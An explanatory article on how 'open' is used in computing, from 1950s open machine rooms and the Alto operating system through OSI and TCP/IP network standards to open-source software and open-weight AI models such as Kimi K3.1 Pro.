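# The meanings of "open" in computing: open systems, open source and open AI models

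## What can be opened: code, interfaces, standards and model weights

In computing, "open" describes a product, standard or service that people outside the organisation behind it can enter, inspect, connect to, use or change. The word has no single definition. Chuang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Openness*, a glossary article for a journal of internet policy, call openness "contextual". It implies access to something otherwise closed or restricted, which differs from field to field.

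OpenVMS, for example, is an operating system, the program that manages a computer's hardware for its other programs. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, first shipped it in 1978 as VMS. According to *Thirty years of OpenVMS*, a history by HP, which later owned the system, Digital announced the new name in October 1990 to emphasise support for open industry standards. The system's source code, the text its programmers write and edit, remained Digital's property. The name was still causing confusion in June 2009, when someone on a mailing list for users of FreeBSD, another operating system, asked whether OpenVMS was true open source software. Polytropon (2009), in *Open_Source*, confirmed another user's reply that it was closed source and explained that "Open" referred to standards and interfaces.

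OpenSSL is a library of encryption routines that other programs use to protect their traffic. Its source code is public, and anyone may change it and pass on the result.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, for public download in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* uses the term "open-weight". The press is less consistent. 问舟 (2026) used both "open weights" and "open source" in one headline, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which announced that the model's weights were open and that it had topped a ranking of "open source" models.

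Outsiders can do different things with open code, interfaces, standards and model weights. A programmer can write software that runs on OpenVMS but has no right to alter the system and sell the result. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code in OpenSSL. Kimi K3.1 Pro's behaviour comes from trillions of numbers, so it has no such line to correct, but a programmer can run the model on rented machines and train it further.

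### Programs, interfaces and standards

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, with lines such as `total = price * quantity`. A program called a compiler translates that line into instructions for a processor to fetch the two values, multiply them and store the result. The translation usually drops the programmers' comments and the names they chose. Someone who has only the compiled program can run it, but will therefore find it hard to understand and even harder to change.

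Those tasks become ordinary work for a user who has the source code. OpenSSL's *Notes for the OpenVMS Platform*, a file that comes with the source, explains how to compile the library for OpenVMS. The developers had tested only the OpenVMS makers' own compiler, version 7.1 or later, and warned that a different one "may require some work". A user with the source can do that work. The file also shows that a program with public source code can run on a proprietary system, because OpenSSL's developers needed to know only how to call OpenVMS from their code, and did not need its source.

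An interface, or API (application programming interface), is the set of calls through which one program uses another without relying on its internal workings. On many operating systems, a program reads data from a file with a call named `read`. It passes a location in memory, a count of bytes and a number that stands for the file. The operating system puts the data in that location and returns the number of bytes it delivered. The call hides how the system arranges files on the disk, so the system's makers can rearrange them without breaking the program.

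A protocol does a similar job between machines by fixing the form and order of the messages they exchange. A web browser sends a request that begins with the word GET and identifies a page. The server replies with a code, such as 200 if the request succeeded or 404 if it has no such page. Because both follow the same protocol, the browser and server can work together even if they were made by companies that have never been in contact.

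That works only if both firms build from the same description. A standard is an agreed, published description of this kind, and an implementation is a working program that follows it. The `read` call belongs to POSIX, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for the interfaces of Unix-like operating systems. In September 1993 more than 75 system suppliers and software developers agreed on a broader common set of interfaces for Unix. In *Industry Leaders Agree on Common Interface Specification for Unix-Based Operating Systems* (1993), Digital Equipment Corporation promised that applications would move more easily between systems while "multiple, competitive implementations" survived. Two makers' systems could accept the same calls without sharing any code, and each maker could keep its own code private.

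Chuang and colleagues define an open standard as a specification that is freely and publicly available for all to implement. People disagree about whether it must also be free of patent royalties and whether outsiders must have a say in drafting it. Chuang and colleagues define a closed system as one whose internal operation is hidden from outsiders, even though others may interoperate with it. Under these definitions, a closed system can follow open standards. OpenVMS comes close to being such a system. It supported POSIX, and X/Open, a non-profit consortium of computer makers, "branded" it, according to a company timeline by Digital Equipment Corporation (1998).

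The source code of OpenVMS was not wholly secret. *The OpenVMS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists CD-ROM sets of the system's source listings, which customers could order. The law can protect code as a trade secret or by copyright. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its holder takes care to keep from them, so publishing it ends the protection. Copyright gives the author of a text, including source code, control over copying and adapting it, even after publication. A customer with the CD-ROMs could therefore read how OpenVMS worked but had no right to publish an improved version. "Proprietary", meaning controlled by one firm, describes such a system better than "secret" does.

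A licence is the copyright holder's permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, usually with conditions. *What is Open Source?*, from VERSO, an open source office at the University of Vermont, describes open source software as software whose copyright holder grants everyone the rights to use, study, change and distribute it for any purpose. Public source code without a licence is therefore not open source, because people can look at it but have to ask permission for most other uses.

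### The parts of an AI model

Developers do not write out an AI model's behaviour line by line. They choose a general form with blanks in it and let a computation fill the blanks from examples. A very small model will do as an illustration. Suppose it estimates the price of a flat from its floor area:

price = w × area + b

The formula, with w and b still unknown, is the architecture. A list of a thousand past sales is the training data. The training code is a program that starts with arbitrary values for w and b, compares the resulting estimates with the real prices, adjusts both values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If it ends at w = 3,000 and b = 20,000, those two numbers are the weights, and the process of finding them is training.

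Running the model means putting a new area into the formula. For 50 square metres, the estimate is 3,000 × 50 + 20,000 = 170,000. Fine-tuning means training the finished weights a little more on a narrower set of examples, such as forty sales in one seaside town, until the estimates suit that town.

Large models follow the same scheme. Their architecture is a neural network, made of layers of connected nodes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active each time it runs, according to TechNode. Moonshot AI made it by taking the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, and training them further on tasks from hundreds of fields. The weights of Kimi K3 were already public, so anyone with enough hardware could have started from them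 too. This is a large part of their value, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The weights store the result in files that anyone can copy.

Many different lists of sales would yield the same w and b, so nobody can recover the list from those two numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which a person can rebuild by compiling its source code. A third party with only the weights, only the training code or only the data cannot reconstruct a model, or even check that the published weights came from the procedure the developer described. Even if the developer releases every part, a second training run may not reproduce the weights exactly. People therefore disagree about which parts count as a model's "source".

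How much the missing parts matter depends on what someone wants to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats access to the weights as key for repurposing a model, and the training code and data as indispensable for reproducing one from scratch. Lambert (2026) bases his terms on the same distinction in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. He uses "open weights" where anyone can download and run the trained weights, as with Kimi, and "open source" where the training data and code are also available. A few developers provide all of this. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released weights, training code and evaluation code under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, and identified every training dataset and the version it used. All of those datasets are public, though users must fetch some from the original providers.

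Customers can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot AI's computers or download the weights and run it elsewhere. Moonshot AI sells access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the company's machines and receive an answer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $10 per million received. For those who download the weights, Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, provides commands to set up a server whose interface is compatible with that of OpenAI, a rival firm. A program written for OpenAI's service can therefore use a private copy of Kimi with little change.

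Few people will do this at home, because 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. As 问舟 pointed out, that is too much for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards.

### Five questions for comparing meanings

When someone calls something open, it helps to ask what the owner has opened and to whom, what those people may do with it and on what terms, and whether the owner can take it back.

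| | OpenVMS | OpenSSL | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is open? | Interfaces that follow published standards | Source code | Weights |
| To whom? | Anyone who writes programs for it; running them takes a licensed copy | Anyone | Anyone who can store the files; running them takes specialised hardware |
| What may they do? | Write programs, and move them to and from other systems with the same interfaces | Read, compile, change and redistribute the code | Run the model, fine-tune it, offer it to others |
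| On what terms? | The maker's commercial licence | An open source licence | Moonshot AI's own licence |
| Can the owner take it back? | Yes, in later releases | Not from those who have a copy | Not from those who have a copy |

The row on terms leaves out a lot of detail. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the licence of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3. Most users could run, change and sell that model freely. However, a company that hosted models as a business needed a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once it and its affiliates had taken in more than $20 million over twelve consecutive months. The licence therefore did not offer the same terms to "anyone", because it excluded, or at least charged, the firms best equipped to run the model for other people.

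A maker can stop supporting an open standard, but it cannot take back copies of software or model weights that people have already downloaded. Digital's customers could at one time install a POSIX package on OpenVMS at no extra charge. *The OpenVMS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* notes that support for the package ended with later releases, although the makers were building parts of POSIX into the system itself. The POSIX standard remained in print throughout, but customers lost one maker's support for one way of using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers' inability to recall open-weight models among the distinctive problems of such models. If Moonshot AI shut its API or kept its next model to itself, existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working. They would also work for someone who broke the licence, which is why *Beyond the Binary* regards technical access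 to weights as a more pressing concern for governance than the legal restrictions on them.

The five questions don't rank products by openness, unlike the graded scales some scholars have drawn up. Outsiders had no right to change OpenVMS's code, but customers could move standard-compliant programs to a competitor's machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer gives away the model's most expensive component, but no standard governs how its successor will behave. Which is "more open" depends on whether the person asking wants to change suppliers or modify the product.

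### The main meanings by date

Older meanings of "open" are still in use alongside newer ones. IBM still advertises AIX, its proprietary version of Unix, as an "open standards-based" operating system, in much the same sense that Digital meant in 1990. The dates below show when each meaning was formalized or came into wide use.

- 1950s to 1970s: an open machine room, where users run the computer themselves, and later an open operating system, whose parts they can replace.
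- From 1977: open systems in networking, meaning computers of different makes that exchange data by shared protocols.
- 1984 to 1996: open systems in the Unix market, meaning products from competing makers that follow common interface standards.
- 1998: open source software, under licences that meet the Open Source Definition.
- 2000s: open APIs, published interfaces to services that their owners continue to run.
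- 2015: the name OpenAI, with openness as the sharing of AI's benefits.
- 2023 and 2024: open-weight models, a line that Lambert begins with Meta's LLaMA of February 2023, and open source AI, which the Open Source Initiative defined in October 2024.

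## Early uses: open machine rooms and open operating systems

Programmers were using "open" as a technical term about thirty years before computer makers advertised "open systems". NIST's *American National Dictionary for Information Processing* (1977) has three entries that begin with the word, but none for "open system". "Open-ended" describes a process or system that people can add to, "open shop" is a way of running a computer room, and "open subroutine" is a way of placing code in a program.

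### Open shop and closed shop

In the 1950s a computer filled a room, and few organisations had more than one or two. Each had to decide who would write the programs and who would work the machine. In an open shop, according to the dictionary, the people with a problem to solve write most of the programs themselves instead of handing the job to specialists. The term can also cover the use of the machine, if the programmer serves as its operator. In a closed shop, staff do this work. (The closed shop of labour relations, which employs only union members, is a different thing.)

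In a shop where users ran the machine, a physicist would load her own punched cards and watch the console, a panel of lights and switches. If the program stopped, she could look for the fault on the spot and try again. If staff ran the machine, she would hand over her cards and come back later for the printout.

According to Ohio State University's *Computer Center Centennial History* (1969), people who used the university's main computer before October 1961 either ran their own jobs or left them for an operator to run one at a time. That month the centre installed an IBM 709 and began running it under a monitor, a program that controls the machine and moves it from one job to the next. Users no longer had access to the console, and some programmers regretted that they could no longer "push the buttons and puzzle over their programs".

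The centre's reason was that both old methods wasted machine time while demand for it was growing fast. Its figures for earlier machines show how much computing was lost while people puzzled at the console. The IBM 650, which arrived in 1956, could do at least 1,500 additions a second, so ten minutes of thought used up time for about 900,000 additions. The IBM 704, which replaced it in 1960, was about a hundred times as fast, so the same ten minutes used up time for about 90 million.

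Users now spent their own time instead. Researchers and students often made three or four trips a day to hand in programs and collect results, and sometimes found that their programs had not run. From April 1962 they could leave programs at a branch office, which sent them to the computer by bus.

Ohio State was still an open shop by the dictionary's first test, however. Researchers and students still wrote their own programs, and the university taught them how. Only the operation of the main computer was closed to them. In the same month as the 709, the centre installed a much smaller IBM 1620, which customers could use "on an open shop basis". In 1969 it offered an IBM 1130 to all research users in the same way, and they used it heavily, mainly for plotting and graphics. Idle time on a small computer wasted little, so the centre could let people sit and think at it.

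### Open and closed subroutines

A subroutine is a block of instructions for a task that a program may need many times, such as finding a square root. *First Glossary of Programming Terminology* (Adams, Backus and colleagues, 1954), written for the Association for Computing Machinery, defined two kinds. The programmer copies an open subroutine into the program's main sequence of instructions at every point where it is needed. A closed subroutine is stored in one place outside the main sequence, and the program jumps to it and then back when it has finished.

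If a square-root subroutine takes 40 instructions and a program needs it in ten places, ten open copies take up 400 instructions. One closed copy takes 40, plus perhaps two at each of the ten places to arrange the jump and the return, which makes 60. The difference mattered on a machine like Ohio State's IBM 650, whose main memory held 2,000 words. But open copies saved the time spent on jumps, and a programmer could adapt one without disturbing the others.

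The computer maker Honeywell's *Glossary of Data Processing and Communications Terms* gives "direct insert" as another name for an open subroutine and "linked" for a closed one. These names are clearer, because the distinction concerns only where the code is. A programmer could read and rewrite a closed subroutine as easily as an open one. Only the first of the five questions for comparing meanings applies here, since no owner is granting anything.

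### An operating system without a boundary

The Alto was a small computer from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. It served one user at a time, so nobody else was waiting for the console. In *An Open Operating System for a Single-User Machine*, Lampson and Sproull (1979) described software that also gave the user control over the operating system.

Most designers of the time thought an operating system should insulate programs from the hardware, so that a program could reach the disk, for example, only through system calls such as `read`. Lampson and Sproull, one of whom had been an early advocate of this approach, called such systems "closed". They objected that the approach got in the way of people with unusual input and output devices, who needed to work close to the hardware. They also objected that it drew a sharp line between system and user, which made the system very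 hard to extend or modify. They proposed instead to offer a set of facilities, any of which the user could "reject, accept, modify or extend".

They built the system as a collection of subroutine packages, with no significant difference between its procedures and those a user might write. One package handled streams, which delivered or accepted items one at a time, such as characters from a keyboard or bytes for a file. Every stream had the same few basic operations, including getting an item, putting an item and testing for the end. To create a stream for a disk file, a program specified two components, one to operate the disk and one to supply working memory. If it specified neither, it got the standard ones. Someone with a large, non-standard disk could therefore write just the component for that disk and use the system's own file streams with it.

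A program could remove parts of the system by calling a procedure named Junta, so named "because it forcibly takes over the machine". The system had thirteen levels, with the most commonly used services at the lowest numbers. The program gave Junta the number of the highest level to keep, and Junta removed everything above it. With the number 10, for example, Junta kept the routines for disk files and the keyboard but removed those for the display, the program loader and the system's free storage. The program could then use the freed memory and draw on the screen in its own way. When the program ended, a procedure named CounterJunta restored the missing levels. A programmer who wanted a different selection could remove nearly everything and build copies of the standard packages into the program.

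This freedom made it harder for programs to work together, since two programs might have kept no part of the system in common. Lampson and Sproull solved this by standardising the format of files on the disk and of packets (units of data) on the network, at a level beneath all the software. Programs written in four very different languages, BCPL, Mesa, Lisp and Smalltalk, could then share files. One program could also transfer control of the whole machine to another. For example, when a programmer pressed a special key, the computer saved its entire memory to a disk file and loaded a debugger, a program for finding faults, from a second file. The debugger could examine and alter the first program by editing its file, then load it back to continue where it had stopped. Each transfer took about a second.

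A system without a boundary also has little protection against faulty programs. The Alto had no hardware to stop a program from overwriting the system in memory, so the designers concentrated on protecting the disk. Each 512-byte page of a file carried a label with the file's identifier and the page number. Before writing to a page, the machine compared this label with the one the program expected, and it abandoned the operation if they differed. If the records of where files lay became scrambled, a program called the Scavenger could rebuild them by reading all the labels, which took about a minute for a standard disk. The labels guarded against accidents, but they would not have stopped a program that gave the right label for a file it should not have changed.

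### What the Alto's openness cost

Lampson and Sproull acknowledged the disadvantages. Users could change almost anything in the system except the disk and network formats. Programs in several languages, maintained by several people, each contained their own code for these formats. Changing a format meant rewriting all of that code, which made such changes "effectively impossible".

The Alto's operating system also could not redirect all file operations, for example to a disk on another computer, without a change to the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that define how it behaves. A closed system can redirect them because every request passes through it, but a program on the Alto could access the disk directly. Lampson and Sproull did not recommend their approach for computers with ample speed and memory, where they preferred to standardise at a higher level, so their case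 for fixing formats beneath the software depended partly on the Alto being a small machine.

Sharing one machine among several users would have been a more basic obstacle. Users of a shared machine need compulsory protection from one another, and Lampson and Sproull accepted that this "sets limits to the openness that can be achieved". A Junta that let one user remove the operating system would remove it for everyone else too. Lampson and Sproull thought a shared machine could offer protected versions of most of their facilities without great changes, but they did not work out how. Ohio State had a similar problem in its machine room, where one person's freedom to sit at the console kept others waiting. The Alto avoided both problems by giving each user a whole computer.

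By 1979 the system was running on hundreds of machines with no central maintenance, and Lampson and Sproull reported a negligible number of complaints about lost information. They judged its openness a success because many different programming environments had been built on it and worked together. They were assessing their own design, however, and did not compare the Alto with a closed system on similar hardware. They also admitted that many programmers had misunderstood "hints", one of the system's central techniques. A program could save time by storing a hint, such as the last known location of a file, but it was supposed to check the hint and look further if it was wrong. Too often, the program instead crashed with a message asking the user to reinstall it. In a closed system, the operating system's designers could have written the recovery procedure once for every program.

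The five questions bring out how much the open shop and the Alto differed, although both gave users control of a machine.

| | Open shop (Ohio State's IBM 1130, 1969) | Alto operating system (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| What is open? | The computer itself | The parts of the operating system |
| To whom? | All research users at the university | Anyone who programs an Alto |
| What may they do? | Run their own programs and operate the machine | Use, remove, replace or build on any part |
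| On what terms? | The computer centre's rules | No licence terms in the paper; programs must keep to the common formats to share files |
| Can the owner take it back? | Yes, as the centre did with its main computer in 1961 | Yes, in a later version, though programs with their own copies of the packages would still have them |

The fourth row shows how far the Alto was from open source software. Lampson and Sproull described what the design let a programmer do at the machine, but did not discuss any right to publish a modified system or pass it to another company.

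### Open systems in biology and in Hewitt's AI research

The phrase "open system" already had a meaning outside computing. In biology and systems theory, an open system exchanges matter, energy or information with its surroundings. A living cell takes in food and expels waste, and would die if the exchange stopped. The organisation theorist Louis Pondy placed open systems one level above control systems, such as thermostats, on a scale of increasing complexity. A control system moves towards a target that someone has set, and so tends to produce uniformity.

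"Open" in this sense describes what something is like and does not imply permission. A cell is open whether or not anyone may inspect or alter it. A bank's cash machine is also open, because it takes in cards and requests and gives out money, even though customers are not allowed to modify it.

Carl Hewitt, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the phrase in another way. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) predicted that computer applications would come to consist of communication between subsystems that different people had developed independently. The developers might compete with one another, work in different places or have different goals and responsibilities. Their subsystems would keep changing and would have no "global objects" that all of them shared, only the ability to communicate.

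Suppose a firm's sales department has a program that shows 500 lamps in stock, while the warehouse's program shows 430. Sales may be counting lamps due tomorrow, and the warehouse may be leaving out lamps reserved for a customer. In a conventional design, both programs would consult one central record and use its figure. An open system in Hewitt's sense has no such record, so the two programs have to exchange messages until they agree on what the firm can promise the next buyer. Hewitt and de Jong therefore listed negotiation among the subjects they wanted to study.

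The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Making Computers Smarter Than Humans* (1985) explained the idea to students. Hewitt wanted a network that worked like "a human organization", in which computers communicated but could still act independently. The article also compared the network to a court of law, an analogy it attributed to Etzioni. Some computers would offer evidence for one view and others would argue against it, until together they reached a verdict that none could have reached alone. Hewitt (1987) used a legal idea himself in *Offices are Open Systems*, where he proposed "due process" as a central activity in how organisations handle information.

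Hewitt's open systems belonged to AI research, but they did not require anyone to publish a program or a model, so the sales department and the warehouse could each keep their code secret. His use of the phrase is closer to that of Open Systems Interconnection, an effort begun in 1977 to standardise communication between computers. A network standard can get the warehouse's figure to the sales department in a form its computer can read. Hewitt was concerned with a later stage, when the two departments have to work out why their figures differ.

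## Open as able to interconnect: network standards from 1977

In the mid-1970s, a warehouse's computer could send stock figures to a sales department's computer only if the two shared a network, which usually meant buying both from the same maker. IBM had Systems Network Architecture, Digital Equipment Corporation had DECnet, and Univac and Burroughs had networks of their own. Each network followed its maker's private conventions for the form and order of messages. Kelty, in *Conceiving Open Systems* (2009), calls these "closed networks", built to connect machines of one make within one firm, such as those in a bank's branches and headquarters.

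Customers with mixed equipment had trouble connecting it. The car maker General Motors had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers, and much of their hardware and software was incompatible. Without a common standard, a company with six makes of computer would have needed 15 converters, one for each pair. With a standard, it would have needed only six pieces of software, one for each make.

### The committee and its name

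In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to form a committee on networks. According to *OSI* (2013), Andrew Russell's history in IEEE Spectrum, the proposal called for standards for "open working" and contrasted this with "self-contained, 'closed' systems", whose designers had given little thought to connecting them with others. "Closed" here meant isolated, so a system could be closed even if its maker published all its code. The British also wanted common standards to help other firms compete with IBM, which dominated computing, and with the state telephone monopolies, which controlled the lines.

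ISO agreed and named the new committee's subject Open Systems Interconnection. Charles Bachman, an American database expert, became chairman. Hubert Zimmermann, a French network researcher who led the work on the overall design, explained the name in *OSI Reference Model* (1980). A system that conformed to the standards would be "open to all other systems obeying the same standards throughout the world".

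In Zimmermann's sense, a computer is open only to other computers that follow the same standards, so its openness depends on others adopting them. Ohio State's IBM 1130, by contrast, was open to people, and a programmer could open up the Alto's operating system without needing a second Alto.

### Open outside, secret inside

Only a system's external behaviour had to conform to the standards. Zimmermann excluded its internal organisation because this was not visible to other systems. He pointed out that computer makers already worked this way in their own networks, where they had to connect models with different internal structures.

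Under ISO/IEC's formal standard *Information technology* (1994), the second edition of the committee's model, any real system that behaves externally as an open system counts as one. Following standards for a system's internal interfaces "can in no way be considered as a condition of openness". Unix makers were by then using "open systems" for standards of that internal kind. A manufacturer could therefore keep its source code and circuit designs secret and still sell a fully open system. Kelty writes that the scheme assumed vendors would write their own secret implementations and have them checked against the standard.

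The committee at first spoke of "Open Systems Architecture", a phrase Zimmermann used in the title of a 1978 paper. It worried that people would take this to mean a plan for the systems themselves, when it was planning only the connections between them, so members came to prefer "Open Systems Interconnection Architecture". They finally chose "Reference Model of Open Systems Interconnection", for reasons that Zimmermann called "unclear".

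### A message passes through the layers

The model divides communication into seven layers, listed here from top to bottom: application, presentation, session, transport, network, data link and physical. Each layer uses the service of the layer below it and communicates with the same layer on the other machine through a protocol.

Suppose the warehouse's program sends the sales program a message that the warehouse has 430 lamps. The two programs work in the application layer, where the agreed format for the message is a product and a whole number. But their computers may store whole numbers differently. The number 430 is 1 × 256 + 174, so it can be stored as two bytes, 1 and 174. One make of computer stores the 1 first and the other the 174. If the sales computer read the warehouse's bytes in its own order, it would get 174 × 256 + 1, or 44,545 lamps.

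The presentation layer prevents this. The presentation software on the two machines negotiates a common form for sending the number, for example the characters 4, 3 and 0. The warehouse's machine translates its number into that form, and the sales machine translates the characters into its own form, so neither has to handle the other's way of storing numbers.

The warehouse's whole stock list may be too long to send in one piece, so the transport layer can cut it into numbered pieces. The transport software at the other end puts the pieces in order and acknowledges those it has received. If no acknowledgement comes back for piece 7, the sender can transmit it again. The network layer, one step down, finds a route for each piece, perhaps through several computers that belong to other organisations. These computers pass the pieces on without using the transport layer.

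As with the `read` call, a maker can change how a layer provides its service without changing the layers above. For example, it can replace a telephone line with optical fibre.

But the model did not contain the protocols. Day and Zimmermann (1983), in *The OSI Reference Model*, warned that two products could conform to the model and still fail to work together, because both might have seven layers but use different message formats. They compared the model to Victorian architecture, since a person can walk into a Victorian building but not into the architecture. A customer who wanted to connect two machines therefore had to ask which protocols they followed.

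Sometimes even that was not enough, because the committee had not settled an old dispute. Telephone engineers wanted computers to set up a connection before sending data, as callers do. Many computer researchers preferred datagrams, packets that travel separately, like letters. The standards came to include both methods. ISO/IEC's text deals with the resulting mismatches in part by classing some systems as "not fully open", so openness in this sense could be a matter of degree. A system falls into this class if its transport layer has to convert from one method to provide the other, because it could not communicate with a system that used the second method throughout.

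### How TCP/IP differed

The protocols that now carry the Internet's traffic came from a rival project. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets from one network to another, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that the data arrive complete and in order. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the underlying design in 1974. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for its development and wanted to link its wired network, the ARPANET, to a radio network without rebuilding either. TCP/IP thus also standardised what passed between systems, not how each system worked internally, so both sets of protocols were open in the same way by Zimmermann's definition. They differed in who wrote them, what the documents cost and whether anyone could copy working code.

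Cerf had first sought an international standard through a group of researchers from several countries, which he chaired. In 1975 the group submitted a datagram protocol to the telephone industry's standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned from the group and went to work at ARPA, where he and Kahn directed the development of the Internet protocols within what IEEE Spectrum calls "the small community of ARPA contractors".

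ISO's committee was much more like a parliament, with delegates from ten countries at its first meeting in 1978 and about 200 people at its Berlin meeting in November 1980. History of Computer Communications' *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)* reports that the American delegation in Berlin wanted to demote the reference model from a standard to a technical report. Then a British delegate condemned the document's English and said his country's experts thought it belonged in the waste-paper basket. This so offended people who had worked on it for nearly three years that resistance to making it a standard collapsed, and the Americans agreed to abstain.

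Historians describe access to these meetings differently. Kelty writes that ISO admitted only representatives of states and companies, whereas the Internet Engineering Task Force, which later took charge of Internet standards, admitted people as individuals. Russell writes that ISO's rules gave any interested party the right to take part. They can both be right, because a computer company could join its national delegation, but a programmer who represented nobody had no obvious way in. The comparison also depends on the date. In 1978, a European competitor of IBM probably had a better chance of taking part in ISO's meetings than of influencing ARPA's project.

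The Internet's researchers published their specifications as "Requests for Comments", which anyone on the network could order by email at no charge, while ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. Kelty explains that standards bodies needed the revenue and assumed that only companies and government agencies would want the documents.

Working code probably mattered more than the price of the printed standards. With ARPA's support, the University of California, Berkeley, built TCP/IP into its version of Unix and generally supplied the source code. A manufacturer could start from that code, improve it, and test the result by connecting it to machines already on the network. ISO's protocols had few implementations to copy, so programmers usually had to start from a long, complex specification. Marc Levilion, an IBM engineer in France, remembered TCP/IP as "something that's free, available,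 you just have to load it".

### Why TCP/IP prevailed

For most of the 1980s, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) looked likely to win out over the Internet. IBM, Digital and Honeywell invested in it, and European governments backed it. In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to require OSI in computers they bought after August 1990. The Internet's subsidised backbone, by contrast, was closed to commercial traffic until 1992.

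But the standards were late. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, one of their supporters, asked in a talk in Europe whether they had come too late, and received a standing ovation. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the standard for computer networks almost everywhere.

Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, blames design by committee, which produced a "hodgepodge of functionality", and credits the practice of testing prototypes throughout the Internet's development. He is a member of the Internet Hall of Fame and was on the winning side, so his verdict calls for some caution. Russell, who interviewed veterans of both projects, reaches a similar conclusion but argues that openness itself was the flaw, because ISO let in everyone with an interest, including firms with reasons to delay. John Day, an American delegate, recalled how IBM's representatives handled their squabbling colleagues: "IBM played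 them like a violin." Delegates even argued over whether to write "will comply" or "should comply".

The network engineer Noel Chiappa thought this put too much weight on the standards process. In *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, Chiappa (2013) pointed to TCP/IP's head start in users. Ten computers on a network can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, so a newcomer gains far more by joining the larger network. This helps explain why a modest lead could grow so quickly. Kelty also points to the World Wide Web, which ran on TCP/IP and led many manufacturers to support TCP/IP. The Web can explain how complete the victory was, but it was not released to the public until 1991, two years after Carpenter's audience gave him a standing ovation.

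Kelty also compares the outcome to a victory of Friedrich Hayek, the economist of spontaneous order, over John Maynard Keynes and government planning. The comparison fits poorly with how TCP/IP spread. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Landweber stresses that two American agencies kept up their funding throughout the 1980s. Companies could use the protocols for free largely because the US government had already paid for them.

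### What makes a standard open

An open specification, which anyone may implement, does not have to come from an open drafting process, in which outsiders can help decide its contents. In the late 1970s, ISO had a fairly open process but charged for its standards. ARPA gave its specifications away, but a small group controlled the design.

Later definitions of "open standard" usually require some of each. A joint resolution of several standards organisations, published by the ITU (the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency), sets these conditions:

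- the organisation develops or approves the standard, and maintains it, by a transparent process based on consensus;
- the process does not exclude "materially affected and interested parties";
- the public can obtain the standard on reasonable terms;
- patent holders license whatever the standard requires on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and may waive payment but need not.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, published a stricter requirement in 2006. As Chuang and colleagues summarise it, the specification must be detailed enough for different makers' implementations to work together, and holders of essential patents must either license them royalty-free or promise not to enforce them against open source software. Chuang and colleagues also cite the World Wide Web Consortium, which requires a transparent, impartial process that anyone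 can join.

Royalties are the main point of dispute. Suppose a standard depends on a patented method, and the patent's owner charges everyone 50 cents a copy. A firm that sells 10,000 devices owes $5,000, which it can add to the price. The author of a free program has no sales to pay from, and she doesn't know how many copies exist because anyone may copy it. The terms are non-discriminatory because everyone faces the same charge, but they still exclude her.

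A ban on royalties also has a drawback, since a patent holder who wants payment can refuse to license an invention, and the standard must then do without it. The ITU accepted royalties in 1998 when it described all its standards as open. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the World Wide Web Consortium and three other bodies also allowed for royalties in a joint statement of principles, under which "fair terms" could range from free licences to paid ones. In *International Telecommunications Union*, an article on opensource.com, a self-described advocate of open standards noted that this part of the statement might raise questions.

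### Russell's thesis: openness as a critique of control

In *Open Standards and the Digital Age*, Russell writes that "open" had a political meaning for engineers of the 1970s and 1980s, who used it to express a commitment to enterprise, innovation and participatory democracy. They were reacting against centrally controlled networks, such as the American telephone monopoly's Bell System. In his account, designing a new network could be a way of criticizing the old one, because it redistributed power that the old one had concentrated.

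The British proposal of 1977 fits this thesis well, since it was directed against closed systems and offered a way around IBM and the telephone monopolies. The thesis also helps explain how the Internet's supporters could take over the word "open" after Open Systems Interconnection failed. They dropped its protocols and kept its opposition to gatekeepers. But IBM also invested in Open Systems Interconnection and helped steer it, so the company too could use a word that had begun as a challenge to its dominance.

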